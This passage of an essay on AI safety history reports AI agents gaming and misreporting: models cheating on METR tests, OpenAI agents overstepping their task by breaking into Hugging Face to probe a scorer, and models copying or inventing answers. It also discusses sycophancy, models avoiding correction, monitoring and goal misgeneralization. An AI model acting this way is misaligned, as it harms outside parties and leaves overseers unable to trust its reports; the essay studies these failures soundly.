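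METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval extending to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting it as success gave over 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

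In July, OpenAI's agents went to much greater lengths to satisfy a scorer, breaking into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for a general way to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to generate the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. This account of their motives is provisional, since the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts.

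The problem also extends beyond one company. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across a benchmark's own page in a web search and took the answer from it. DeepSeek's V3, asked to reproduce a paper's results, failed to open a file and submitted a value it had simply typed in.

The 2016 forecast was right, and two of the six causes it listed fit the new cases closely. The proposed remedies have worked less well. Amodei and colleagues offered ten, all tentative, and said that a full solution seemed very difficult. One was careful engineering, including isolating the agent from the source of its reward. OpenAI isolated its agents, but they found a way out. Another was the trip wire, a deliberate weakness that an honest agent would leave alone and that alerts the developers if an agent exploits it. Developers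 now rely on general monitoring, a related idea, and METR credits OpenAI's monitoring with bringing incidents to light. But monitoring mostly catches reward hacking after it has happened. The forecast didn't prevent reward hacking a decade later, but because of it evaluators knew to look for the problem.

### Learning from human preferences

Amodei and colleagues also suggested that a system could learn its reward from a small amount of human feedback, so nobody would have to write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues got this to work a year later in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers.

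In their method, an agent acts in a game or a simulation while people watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the clip they prefer. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to assign rewards that agree with their choices. The agent trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour for people to judge. If the predictor gives two clips total rewards of *A* and *B*, it expects a person to prefer the first with probability

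exp(*A*) ÷ (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*))

If two options have rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses the first is 73%. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, since they make mistakes even in easy cases. This lowers the chance from 73% to 71%.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for the agents to do nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, the agents improved a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, they beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The human work took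 between 30 minutes and five hours.

The most striking result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. It's hard to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but people recognise a good one at once. After 900 human comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

The experiments also showed a flaw in one of the 2016 proposals. Amodei and colleagues had suggested that designers might stop an agent from tampering with its reward by training the reward function beforehand and then keeping it fixed, though they warned that this could create other weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues tried something very similar by collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up endless rallies. They concluded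 that people have to keep judging the agent as it learns.

None of this involved the transformer, the architecture of today's chatbots. Researchers at Google published it in the same month, June 2017, so Christiano and colleagues could not have designed their method around it. But the method needs only a system that people can train by reward and whose outputs they can compare. OpenAI began to apply it to language models in 2019. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues replaced the video clips with written answers and kept essentially the same formula. People preferred the answers of their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in a similar way.

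Early safety researchers supplied this remedy about five years before it became important, without knowing the architecture, and the whole industry later adopted it. They don't deserve all the credit. Christiano and colleagues list earlier work on learning from human ratings that goes back to 2011, and companies with language models to sell would have had good reason to invent something similar. The method also made those models much more useful to customers, so it probably sped up AI development as well as making it safer.

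The central weakness of learning from human preferences was visible from the start, because the system learns to produce what people approve of, which may differ from what is good. In its 2017 announcement of the work, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, let agents learn from human demonstrations as well as comparisons. Their agents became better than people at two of nine games without seeing the score, but some still exploited errors in the learned reward.

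Language models have the same weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human approval made a model better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check its answers, but no better at the tasks themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and said it had put too much weight on their short-term reactions.

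Long tasks make the weakness worse. In 2017, a contractor needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Amodei and colleagues had foreseen this too, and used the term scalable oversight for the problem of training a system well when people can check only a small part of what it does.

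### Goals that differ from the training goal

Even a perfect measure would not determine what a system ends up trying to do. METR was testing Sol rather than training it, so cheating earned Sol no reward. Sol probably cheated because of a habit or goal it had acquired in training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced terms for this. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well on a training objective, and the paper calls the algorithm that does this the base optimizer. If the resulting network itself searches through possible actions for the ones that best achieve some objective, it is a mesa-optimizer. Its objective can differ from the training objective, even if the developers chose the training objective perfectly. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two match. Soares had given a similar warning in his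 Google talk, but the 2019 paper separated this problem from that of choosing a good training objective.

The best-known experiment on such a difference came soon afterwards, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score in every training level, so more training on those levels could not have taught the agent the difference.

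Moving the coin in some training levels reduces the error. This is easy once somebody knows which two goals the agent might confuse, but the developers of a general-purpose model would have to think of every such pair.

Whether the agent in CoinRun is a mesa-optimizer is less clear, since running to the right may just be a reflex. Other networks are closer to being mesa-optimizers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal states with 92% accuracy. The network had evidently learned to look ahead, although nobody had programmed it to. This is evidence that training can produce planning, but because chess has a fixed aim, it is only weak evidence about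 whether training produces the wrong goals. Researchers have also reported language models that try to avoid correction or oversight, but they still disagree about whether a stable learned goal explains this.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) described a real failure in broad terms, but the mechanism it emphasised remains unproven in the models that matter most. Developers still have no general answer to the question of how to align a mesa-optimizer.

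### Did early writers expect machines to misunderstand people?

The oldest and most disputed case is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so he shows it a photograph of her and asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

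Today's language models rarely make this kind of mistake. *Alignment is proven tractable*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a child who asks a model where to find the farm that the family dog went to. The model correctly inferred that it should tell the child to ask their parents.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that such abilities should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger more optimistic. He distinguishes between an AI understanding what people value, people having a usable specification of those values, and an AI caring about them. His claim is about the specification. He argues that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person and gave its verdicts in plain words, so people could use its successors as the "human value function" that the owner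 of the Outcome Pump lacked. He accepts that MIRI's researchers always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI expected this to be hard. Soares described a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

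Yudkowsky added a preface to his essay in May 2024, saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay was about the large amount of information in human values, all of which would have to get into the AI's goals, and had never been about what a superintelligence could predict or understand. On this view, getting a model to describe those values well is easier than getting it to pursue them.

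Early MIRI texts support both Barnett and Yudkowsky. Years before GPT-4, in a research agenda that Barnett quotes, Soares and Fallenstein warned that a system must pursue the intended goals as well as be clever enough to work them out. Yudkowsky makes the same point. But in the same passage, they called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's intentions in a form a machine could use, even for simple tasks, and recommended that machines learn values from data instead. Language models have since done much of that learning as a by-product of training on human text.

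The early writers seem to have been wrong mainly about the order in which AI would gain its abilities. In 2010, Yudkowsky approved of a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected such good language ability so early. Barnett suspects they thought it would arrive just before human-level AI, too late to be useful. Someone who expected that would naturally study goals written in mathematics.

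It is unclear how much the early arrival helps, because a judge that is good enough for everyday questions may not be good enough for a powerful optimizer to maximise. Suppose a language model rates plans sensibly out of ten, except that one plan in every thousand is harmful and mistakenly gets a ten. Someone who asks about ten plans has a 99% chance of seeing no such error. A machine that searches a million plans for the highest rating will find about a thousand such errors, and if no good plan scores above nine, it will choose a harmful one. Amodei and colleagues had listed this weakness of learned rewards among their six causes of reward hacking.

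It is also unclear which values the model has learned. A language model can report quite well what people say they value when asked. But if "human values" instead means what people would want after long reflection, as in Bostrom's indirect normativity, nobody has a reliable answer to check the model against.

Evidence from 2026 supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. METR describes agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face although they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Unlike the broom, they knew roughly what people wanted, but they did something else. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI might act nicely 95% of the time today for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome for humanity. That is a fair reason not to infer too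 much from GPT-4's good behaviour, but it doesn't answer Barnett's claim that specification has turned out easier than MIRI expected, and he seems right about that.

### The score, and what it leaves out

| Early work | Did it foresee a failure? | Did developers use its remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| The complexity of wishes (2007) | Yes, for goals that people write by hand, but it offered no hint that machines would soon grasp ordinary requests | No |
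| Reward hacking (2016) | Yes, including its growth with capability | In part, through isolation and monitoring |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | Yes, errors in the learned reward | Yes, across the industry |
| Learned optimization (2019) | Yes in outline, though its mechanism is unproven | No, it mainly posed the question |

Early researchers were better at foreseeing failures than at supplying remedies. Their one great success, learning from preferences, came from experiments on existing systems. Those systems were crude, but they learned from reward, as later ones do. Corrigibility theory and logical induction started from ideal agents instead, and have not yet produced a method that developers use. This suggests that substitutes for the real system can be valuable long before it exists, as Christiano argued in his case for preparing for "prosaic" AI. However, it is weak evidence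 against theory, because it rests on a single success.

These four cases are a biased sample, because people still discuss the early work that turned out to matter and have mostly forgotten the rest. Nobody appears to have counted how much there was. Four successes from ten serious lines of work would be an excellent record, but four from two hundred would be only 2%. Amodei and colleagues listed ten remedies for reward hacking before anyone knew which would succeed, so their list is a fairer sample, though a small one. Some of the remedies, such as isolation, are now routine, while others, such as hiding from an agent how its reward is produced, have not become a standard part of training language models.

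A success rate of 2% could still justify the effort if one attempt in two hundred were as useful as learning from preferences. The count may also miss some benefits, because a failure that somebody foresaw and quietly prevented through design leaves little trace. But three of the four cases come from a small circle of researchers who read one another's work, so they are not independent evidence.

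All four also concern systems that people could still correct, so they are weak evidence about how well early work would hold up on the first critical try.

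## Can a machine be made safe before anyone knows how to build it?

The method of learning from human preferences carried over to a new architecture, but the researchers who developed it could test it on simple learning systems. Today's models may be too unlike a superintelligence to serve the same purpose. Three well-known critics of Bostrom's position argue that it is too early to work on controlling such a machine, or that nobody needs to work on it as a separate problem. All three argue by comparison with other technologies, so the history of technology is a fair test of their arguments.

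### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015, when he told Splinter in *The case against killer robots* that he saw no realistic path from the software he and others were building to software that turned evil. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, a comparison quoted in *Superintelligence 29*, the last set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he also pointed out that people had not even landed on the planet.

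Ng was making claims about both time and knowledge. He thought dangerous AI was hundreds or thousands of years away, an estimate he repeated to Stanford GSB (2017). But a distant danger is not in itself a reason to wait. Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, noted in a reply to another sceptic that he and Bostrom also expected the danger to be decades away.

The claim about knowledge is the better argument. Ng believed that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that programs for translating English into Chinese had processed nearly all the existing parallel text, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. People evidently learned in some other way, and Ng did not know how to work productively on a machine whose algorithm did not yet exist.

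Researchers did lack the final design, as he said, but he was wrong that they could do nothing useful. Christiano and colleagues published their work on human preferences two years after the interview, and within seven years companies were using it to train chatbots.

The comparison with Mars also makes the problem look easier to postpone than it is. If a Martian town of 1,000 people doubled every 25 years, it would take 500 years to reach a billion, and the colonists could see overpopulation coming long beforehand by counting themselves. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 29* found Ng's view "somewhat reasonable" for technical work, but objected that nothing so obvious would mark the moment when work on AI became possible, and that this moment might come too late. The reader suggested that sceptics name a sign in advance, such as a test that AI would have to pass, and start work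 when it appeared.

Ng did not name one. Fortune (2024) still listed him and Yann LeCun among the research leaders who did not share the AI safety community's outlook.

### Airliners in 1925

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as head of alignment at OpenAI. He wrote, in a statement reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award, replied that nobody yet had even a rough idea of how to build something cleverer than a cat, and that finding one should come first.

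In the same reply, LeCun imagined someone in 1925 demanding a way to control aircraft that carried hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed. Engineers later did so through decades of careful refinement, without any special recipe for safety. LeCun had used the comparison before, with 1930 as the year, in Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (2023).

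The choice of 1925 matters more than LeCun may have intended, because the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. From then on, people could ask what would happen to turbine blades at high temperatures, although no such engine ran until 1937. In aviation too, some safety work had to wait for the engine, but some was possible even in 1925. Pilots needed instruments for flying in cloud whatever engine their aircraft had, and the American pilot James Doolittle made the first flight entirely on instruments in 1929. Jet pilots later relied on the same principle.

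LeCun has since left Meta to start AMI Labs, and his position in 2026 is if anything firmer. He said that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face were "totally preventable", because the agents did exactly what their makers asked and the isolated environments meant to hold them were leaky and badly designed (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on 12 October, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also argued that no overpowering system will appear suddenly, because AI improves gradually in many separate areas (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

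He also still thinks the architecture is missing. In Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence"* (2026), he denies that language models are a viable route to human-like intelligence. AMI Labs is working on "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions. Like Byrnes, then, he expects a different design to succeed.

But LeCun considers safety before the machine exists. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are controllable and safe by design, rather than through later fine-tuning. He can pursue this because he is choosing the architecture himself. His programme therefore shows that someone with a partial design can start work on safety before the system is finished, which is most of what Christiano claimed for "prosaic" AI.

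### Problems that people can expect to solve

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Nicholas Agar (2016), a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, gives a different reason not to worry. He accepts that nobody can yet solve the control problem but thinks it rational to expect a solution, whereas it would be silly to build cages for dinosaurs in the hope that somebody would invent time travel. He compares the control problem to the range of electric cars. In 2015 the best car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Although nobody knew how to build a much better battery, everyone knew roughly where one would come from, so urban planners could reasonably count on it.

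Agar grouped the control problem with the batteries because he expected progress in AI to solve it. It was easier to give machines knowledge than the ability to act. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and it could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there. Agar therefore expected the first AI agents to be clumsy. If a system that studies the causes of cancer formed the goal of giving people cancer, it would probably start by telling everyone nearby to smoke and use sunbeds, and its operators would notice. They could correct it and try again many times before any agent became skilful.

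He also points out that Bostrom's thought experiments show that people would probably lose to a superintelligence that wanted them dead, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

Part of Agar's forecast has come true. Batteries improved, and some electric cars now travel well over 600 kilometres on a charge. The first AI agents were clumsy, and developers have caught and corrected much of their misbehaviour. But he assumed that programmers could "rewrite any offending lines of code", and a trained neural network has no such lines. Developers can only train it further and hope that the bad goal has gone.

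The battery comparison also assumes that progress is easy to measure. A driver who runs out of power after 500 kilometres knows the battery's range, but an operator can't learn from 500 days of good behaviour what an agent would do with more power. So even if a solution exists, there is reason to doubt that ordinary product development will find it. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin bears on the gap in Bostrom's argument because it shows that a system can acquire a goal nobody intended. Such a goal is far from a wish to kill people, but the result makes the first step of Bostrom's story less fanciful than it was in 2016.

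### Codes against a computer that did not exist

Cryptographers have designed a defence against a machine decades before anyone could build it. Much of the internet's security has relied on a problem that ordinary computers cannot, as far as anyone knows, solve in a reasonable time: recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do this, although no quantum computer capable of a useful calculation existed at the time.

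Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, 15 can be factored using the remainders when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 share factors with 15, since 48 is a multiple of 3 and 50 is a multiple of 5. For a typical 617-digit internet key, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find its length.

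The algorithm is the same whether engineers build the computer from superconducting circuits or trapped ions, but the hardware determines when the attack becomes possible. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking such a key would take 20 million qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and in 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to less than a million. Neither estimate changed which codes were in danger. Cryptographers had known since 1994 which mathematical problems to avoid, so they could look for codes based on others, such as finding the nearest point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions.

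In December 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for public-key cryptography that could resist attacks by quantum computers. It published the 69 it accepted for a first round and encouraged everyone to attack them, and many failed. In the summer of 2022, just after NIST had chosen a candidate called SIKE for further study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke it at its lowest security level in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. SIKE's central idea was 11 years old, and the attack drew on a 1997 theorem that cryptographers had overlooked.

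Researchers discovered that SIKE was insecure without needing a quantum computer, but tests on ordinary computers could not show that the surviving codes were secure, because a quantum algorithm that nobody has found might still break them. In April 2024, Yilei Chen published an algorithm that seemed to threaten the grid problems on which the leading candidates relied, but other researchers found a mistake in it about a week later. NIST issued its first three standards that August, 30 years after Shor's discovery, and in 2025 it chose a backup based on different mathematics.

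A finished design still has to reach the world's computers. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used the new kind of encryption. Adoption of the new digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, had been much slower. The migration is still incomplete in 2026, and the US government aims to finish moving its own systems by 2035.

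That may be too late for some secrets, because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca adds the time needed to replace the old codes to the time secrets must be kept, and compares the total with the time until a capable quantum computer arrives. If a hospital needs eight years to change its software and its records must stay private for ten, the total is 18 years. If the computer arrives in 15, some records will be exposed for up to three years, even though the defence already existed.

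### The Chicago pile

The first nuclear reactor is a harder case for anyone who wants to finish safety work early. Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. That day the team let *k* rise to about 1.0006.

A neutron in such a pile takes about a thousandth of a second to cause another fission. If each fission had released all its neutrons immediately, the power would have grown by a factor of 1.0006 a thousand times a second, doubling about every 1.2 seconds. In one minute it would have grown by a factor of about four quadrillion, too fast for anyone to control by moving rods in and out by hand.

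Fortunately, about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear late. They come from fragments of the split atoms, which take about 13 seconds on average to release them. The average time from one fission to the next is then roughly

0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

which is 85 times as long. On this rough sum, the power doubles about every 100 seconds. Fermi's team saw it double about every two minutes, which left plenty of time to push the rods back in.

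This protection ends once *k* passes about 1.0065, because the reaction can then grow without the late neutrons. At 1.02 it would double nearly 20 times a second. The limit is lower for plutonium-239, where only about 0.2% of the neutrons are late, so a *k* of 1.003 would be manageable with uranium-235 but disastrous with plutonium.

The physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anybody had discovered fission. He could have worked out then that a reaction with *k* above one would run away and that the operators would need a way to absorb neutrons, but not whether they would have minutes or milliseconds to use it. That depended on delayed neutrons, which Richard Roberts and his colleagues in Washington discovered early in 1939, less than four years before the Chicago pile ran.

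Yudkowsky used the pile in a 2008 paper to show how abruptly a self-sustaining process can begin. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares use nuclear reactors as an example of unusually unforgiving engineering, because the process can move faster than its operators can respond, it amplifies itself, and the margin between a useful reactor and an explosion is narrow. Reactor designers at least had a good theory of what happened inside their machines, but AI developers have no comparable theory.

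That contrast is fair, and stronger than the comparison of thresholds. Anyone who knows the theory can clearly see a pile approaching its threshold. Below that point, the pile multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Fermi's team had built about 30 smaller piles and knew what to measure. As they added layers to the final, larger pile, they could plot the inverse of this figure and predict when it would reach zero and the pile would become critical. AI developers have many curves that track capability, but nobody has found a quantity that falls to zero at the point where a system could escape control.

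The case also gives Yudkowsky's opponents some reason for optimism. The delay was natural, and physicists found it while their experiments were still harmless. An intelligence explosion might have a similar delay, since a new model currently needs a long training run before it can help design the next one. But unlike the fixed decay time of a fission fragment, that training run could become shorter with better algorithms.

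### What decides whether advance design works

| | Can people state the threat without the final design? | Can they test a defence without the real machine? | Can they survive early failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | Yes, for the known attacks | In part: ordinary computers can expose weak codes | Yes, if a code fails before people rely on it |
| The first reactor | In outline, but not how fast it would grow | Yes, with smaller piles and a sound theory | Yes, below the threshold |
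| Jet airliners | In part | Yes, with models and test flights | Yes, at the cost of lives |
| Superintelligence | In outline | In part, with weaker systems | Yes for weak systems, perhaps not for the strongest |

Cryptographers design codes to withstand precisely described attacks. Safety researchers know that a superintelligence might resist correction, but not how, so they cannot simply avoid the problems it would be good at. Cryptographers are nevertheless used to opponents cleverer than themselves. They assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and some of their results hold against an attacker of any intelligence. For example, Claude Shannon proved that a message encrypted with a random key as long as the message reveals nothing about its content except its length, provided the key is never reused.

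Such a proof covers only the attacks that its assumptions describe. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to do a calculation can reveal its secret key, even if the mathematics is perfect. In 2023, researchers found such a leak in some programs that used one of the codes NIST was about to standardise. Bostrom's boxed AI that sends radio signals by shuffling electrons would exploit the same kind of gap in the assumptions. Engineers can expect such gaps, but they need the actual program and hardware to find them.

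Testing is harder for superintelligence than for codes or reactors. When somebody breaks a code, the recovered key proves it. Uranium behaves the same whether or not a physicist is measuring it, but a capable AI might not. A weaker system's good record is therefore poorer evidence about its successor than a small pile's behavior was about a large one's. Experiments on weaker systems can still expose bad methods, much as an ordinary computer was enough to break SIKE, and a method that fails on a weak system probably should not be trusted on a strong one.

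Parts of the control problem belong in different rows of the table. Some of capability control is ordinary computer security, such as keeping outsiders from stealing a model or the model from rewriting its own permissions. Designers can describe those attacks fairly well and test them on weaker systems. Giving a machine the right aims looks more like making a reactor safe in 1934. People can say what would go wrong and which question has to be answered before anyone crosses the threshold, but the answer depends on facts about a machine that nobody has examined.

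A general safeguard can fail because of one detail of a particular design. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods into the core. The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends that briefly increased the reaction in part of the core and helped cause the explosion. Any reactor designer could have said in advance that a reactor needs a shutdown button, but only someone who had studied how this design behaved at low power, with most of the rods withdrawn, could have known that the button was dangerous. Soviet engineers had noticed the effect at another plant three years earlier.

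### Learning from crashes

LeCun is right that aviation became safe mainly through experience, but much of that experience came from accidents. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air within three months, and 56 people died. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, then put another Comet's fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal tore. Designers of later jets used these findings.

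That method works only if people survive the failure with the means to investigate it, and if they can reproduce it. The Comet's fuselage tore in the test tank for the same reason it tore in flight, and investigators didn't have to consider whether it was deliberately behaving differently under test.

Regulators also protected aircraft while engineers were still gaining experience with engines. Smithsonian magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* describes a rule, dating from the days of unreliable piston engines, that kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flying time of an airport where they could land. The rule assumed that an engine would sometimes fail, and it kept such failures from causing crashes. A twin-engine Boeing 767 did not receive permission to fly directly from St Louis to Frankfurt until 1985, after jet engines had proved far more reliable.

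AI developers could follow that example by limiting what a system may do until its record justifies more. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face might be useful in the way a crash can be, since investigators could study it and OpenAI strengthened its isolation afterwards. LeCun believes the failure was preventable, but this is less reassuring given that one of the world's best-funded laboratories did not prevent it. He also says the agents did what they were asked, which fits poorly with METR's finding that some of them recognised the attack as outside their task.

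The comparison with jets also starts from a technology that turned out well. Engineers tried to make hydrogen airships safe for passengers too, but airlines gave them up after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Travellers could do without airships, and the accident didn't stop them from switching to aeroplanes.

LeCun gave his best answer in Seoul, where he argued that if AI improves gradually and in separate areas, a smaller failure will precede every serious one, and developers can learn from each. This is a forecast about AI takeoff, and the history of aviation doesn't support it because aircraft never designed their own successors. A developer who relies on it still needs to know which small failures to look for and to have the limits in place before the first one happens.

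## Is safety work worth more early or late?

Even if researchers can do useful safety work before they know the architecture, they might achieve more by waiting, because they will later have better tools and a clearer view of the problem. But if they wait too long, they will run out of time.

In the last chapter of his 2014 book, Bostrom recommends working on questions whose answers people need by a deadline, and leaving the ones that can wait. As *Superintelligence 29* summarises his reasoning, a discovery makes information arrive earlier than it otherwise would. A mathematician who proves a theorem twenty years before somebody else would have gives the world twenty extra years' use of it. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, those years matter little, and Bostrom quotes a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, shows that the winner could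 have done something important and didn't. People or machines will probably also be better at answering such questions later.

The rule also helps divide up the control problem. If indirect normativity works, people can leave many deep questions about value to the superintelligence, but they need to know how to make it accept correction before they switch it on. The rule doesn't settle when to start, though, because work that must be finished by a deadline doesn't necessarily benefit from being done years early.

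### Ord's five factors

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked how the value of work on existential risks, such as human extinction, depends on when people do it. He identified one factor that favours late work and four that favour early work.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI was not the greatest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but working later would have been less of a gamble. Not knowing the architecture makes early work a bigger gamble. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, wrote in *Decision-relevant uncertainty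 in AI safety*, a Future of Life Institute grant summary, that he did not expect superintelligent systems to have the architectures then in use.

Course setting means changing the direction of a whole effort. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs people who can work on several, it gains more by noticing the mistake in the first year than in the tenth. Self-improvement is also worth more early, which is why people usually take a degree at the start of a career.

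Growth is work that increases how much work people can do later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can do much better. Ord thought an early hour of it could well lead to a hundred extra hours of work, at least until the people who are easiest to interest have joined. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

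The last factor is serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, so a tall building needs an early start no matter how many builders there are. Ord was least certain about this factor. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much early as late. These rough judgements depended on human-level AI being a long way off. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly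 on growth, self-improvement and course setting, and doing more of the direct research after that.

He allowed for some early research where it would show whether a risk was real, attract academics or help raise money. A movement that only talked about future research would struggle to keep its members.

### One year of research, now or later

Suppose a researcher can do a year of work now or a year once the architecture is clear, and the later year is worth 1. If there is a 25% chance that the present type of design will turn out to be the one that matters, and work on the wrong type is useless, the year now is worth only 0.25 directly. But it may also train a student or produce a tool that saves other people time. If it makes *g* extra years of later research possible, its total value is 0.25 + *g*, so early work is worth more when *g* exceeds 0.75, or nine months.

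This assumes that the researcher will get the chance to work later. Now add a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives first. In that case it will probably have something like today's design, which is why *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats research on current methods as more likely to be relevant if AI comes soon. If the design is certain to be today's in that case, the two options are worth

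- a year later: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- a year now: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.25 + *g*) = 0.4 + 0.8*g*

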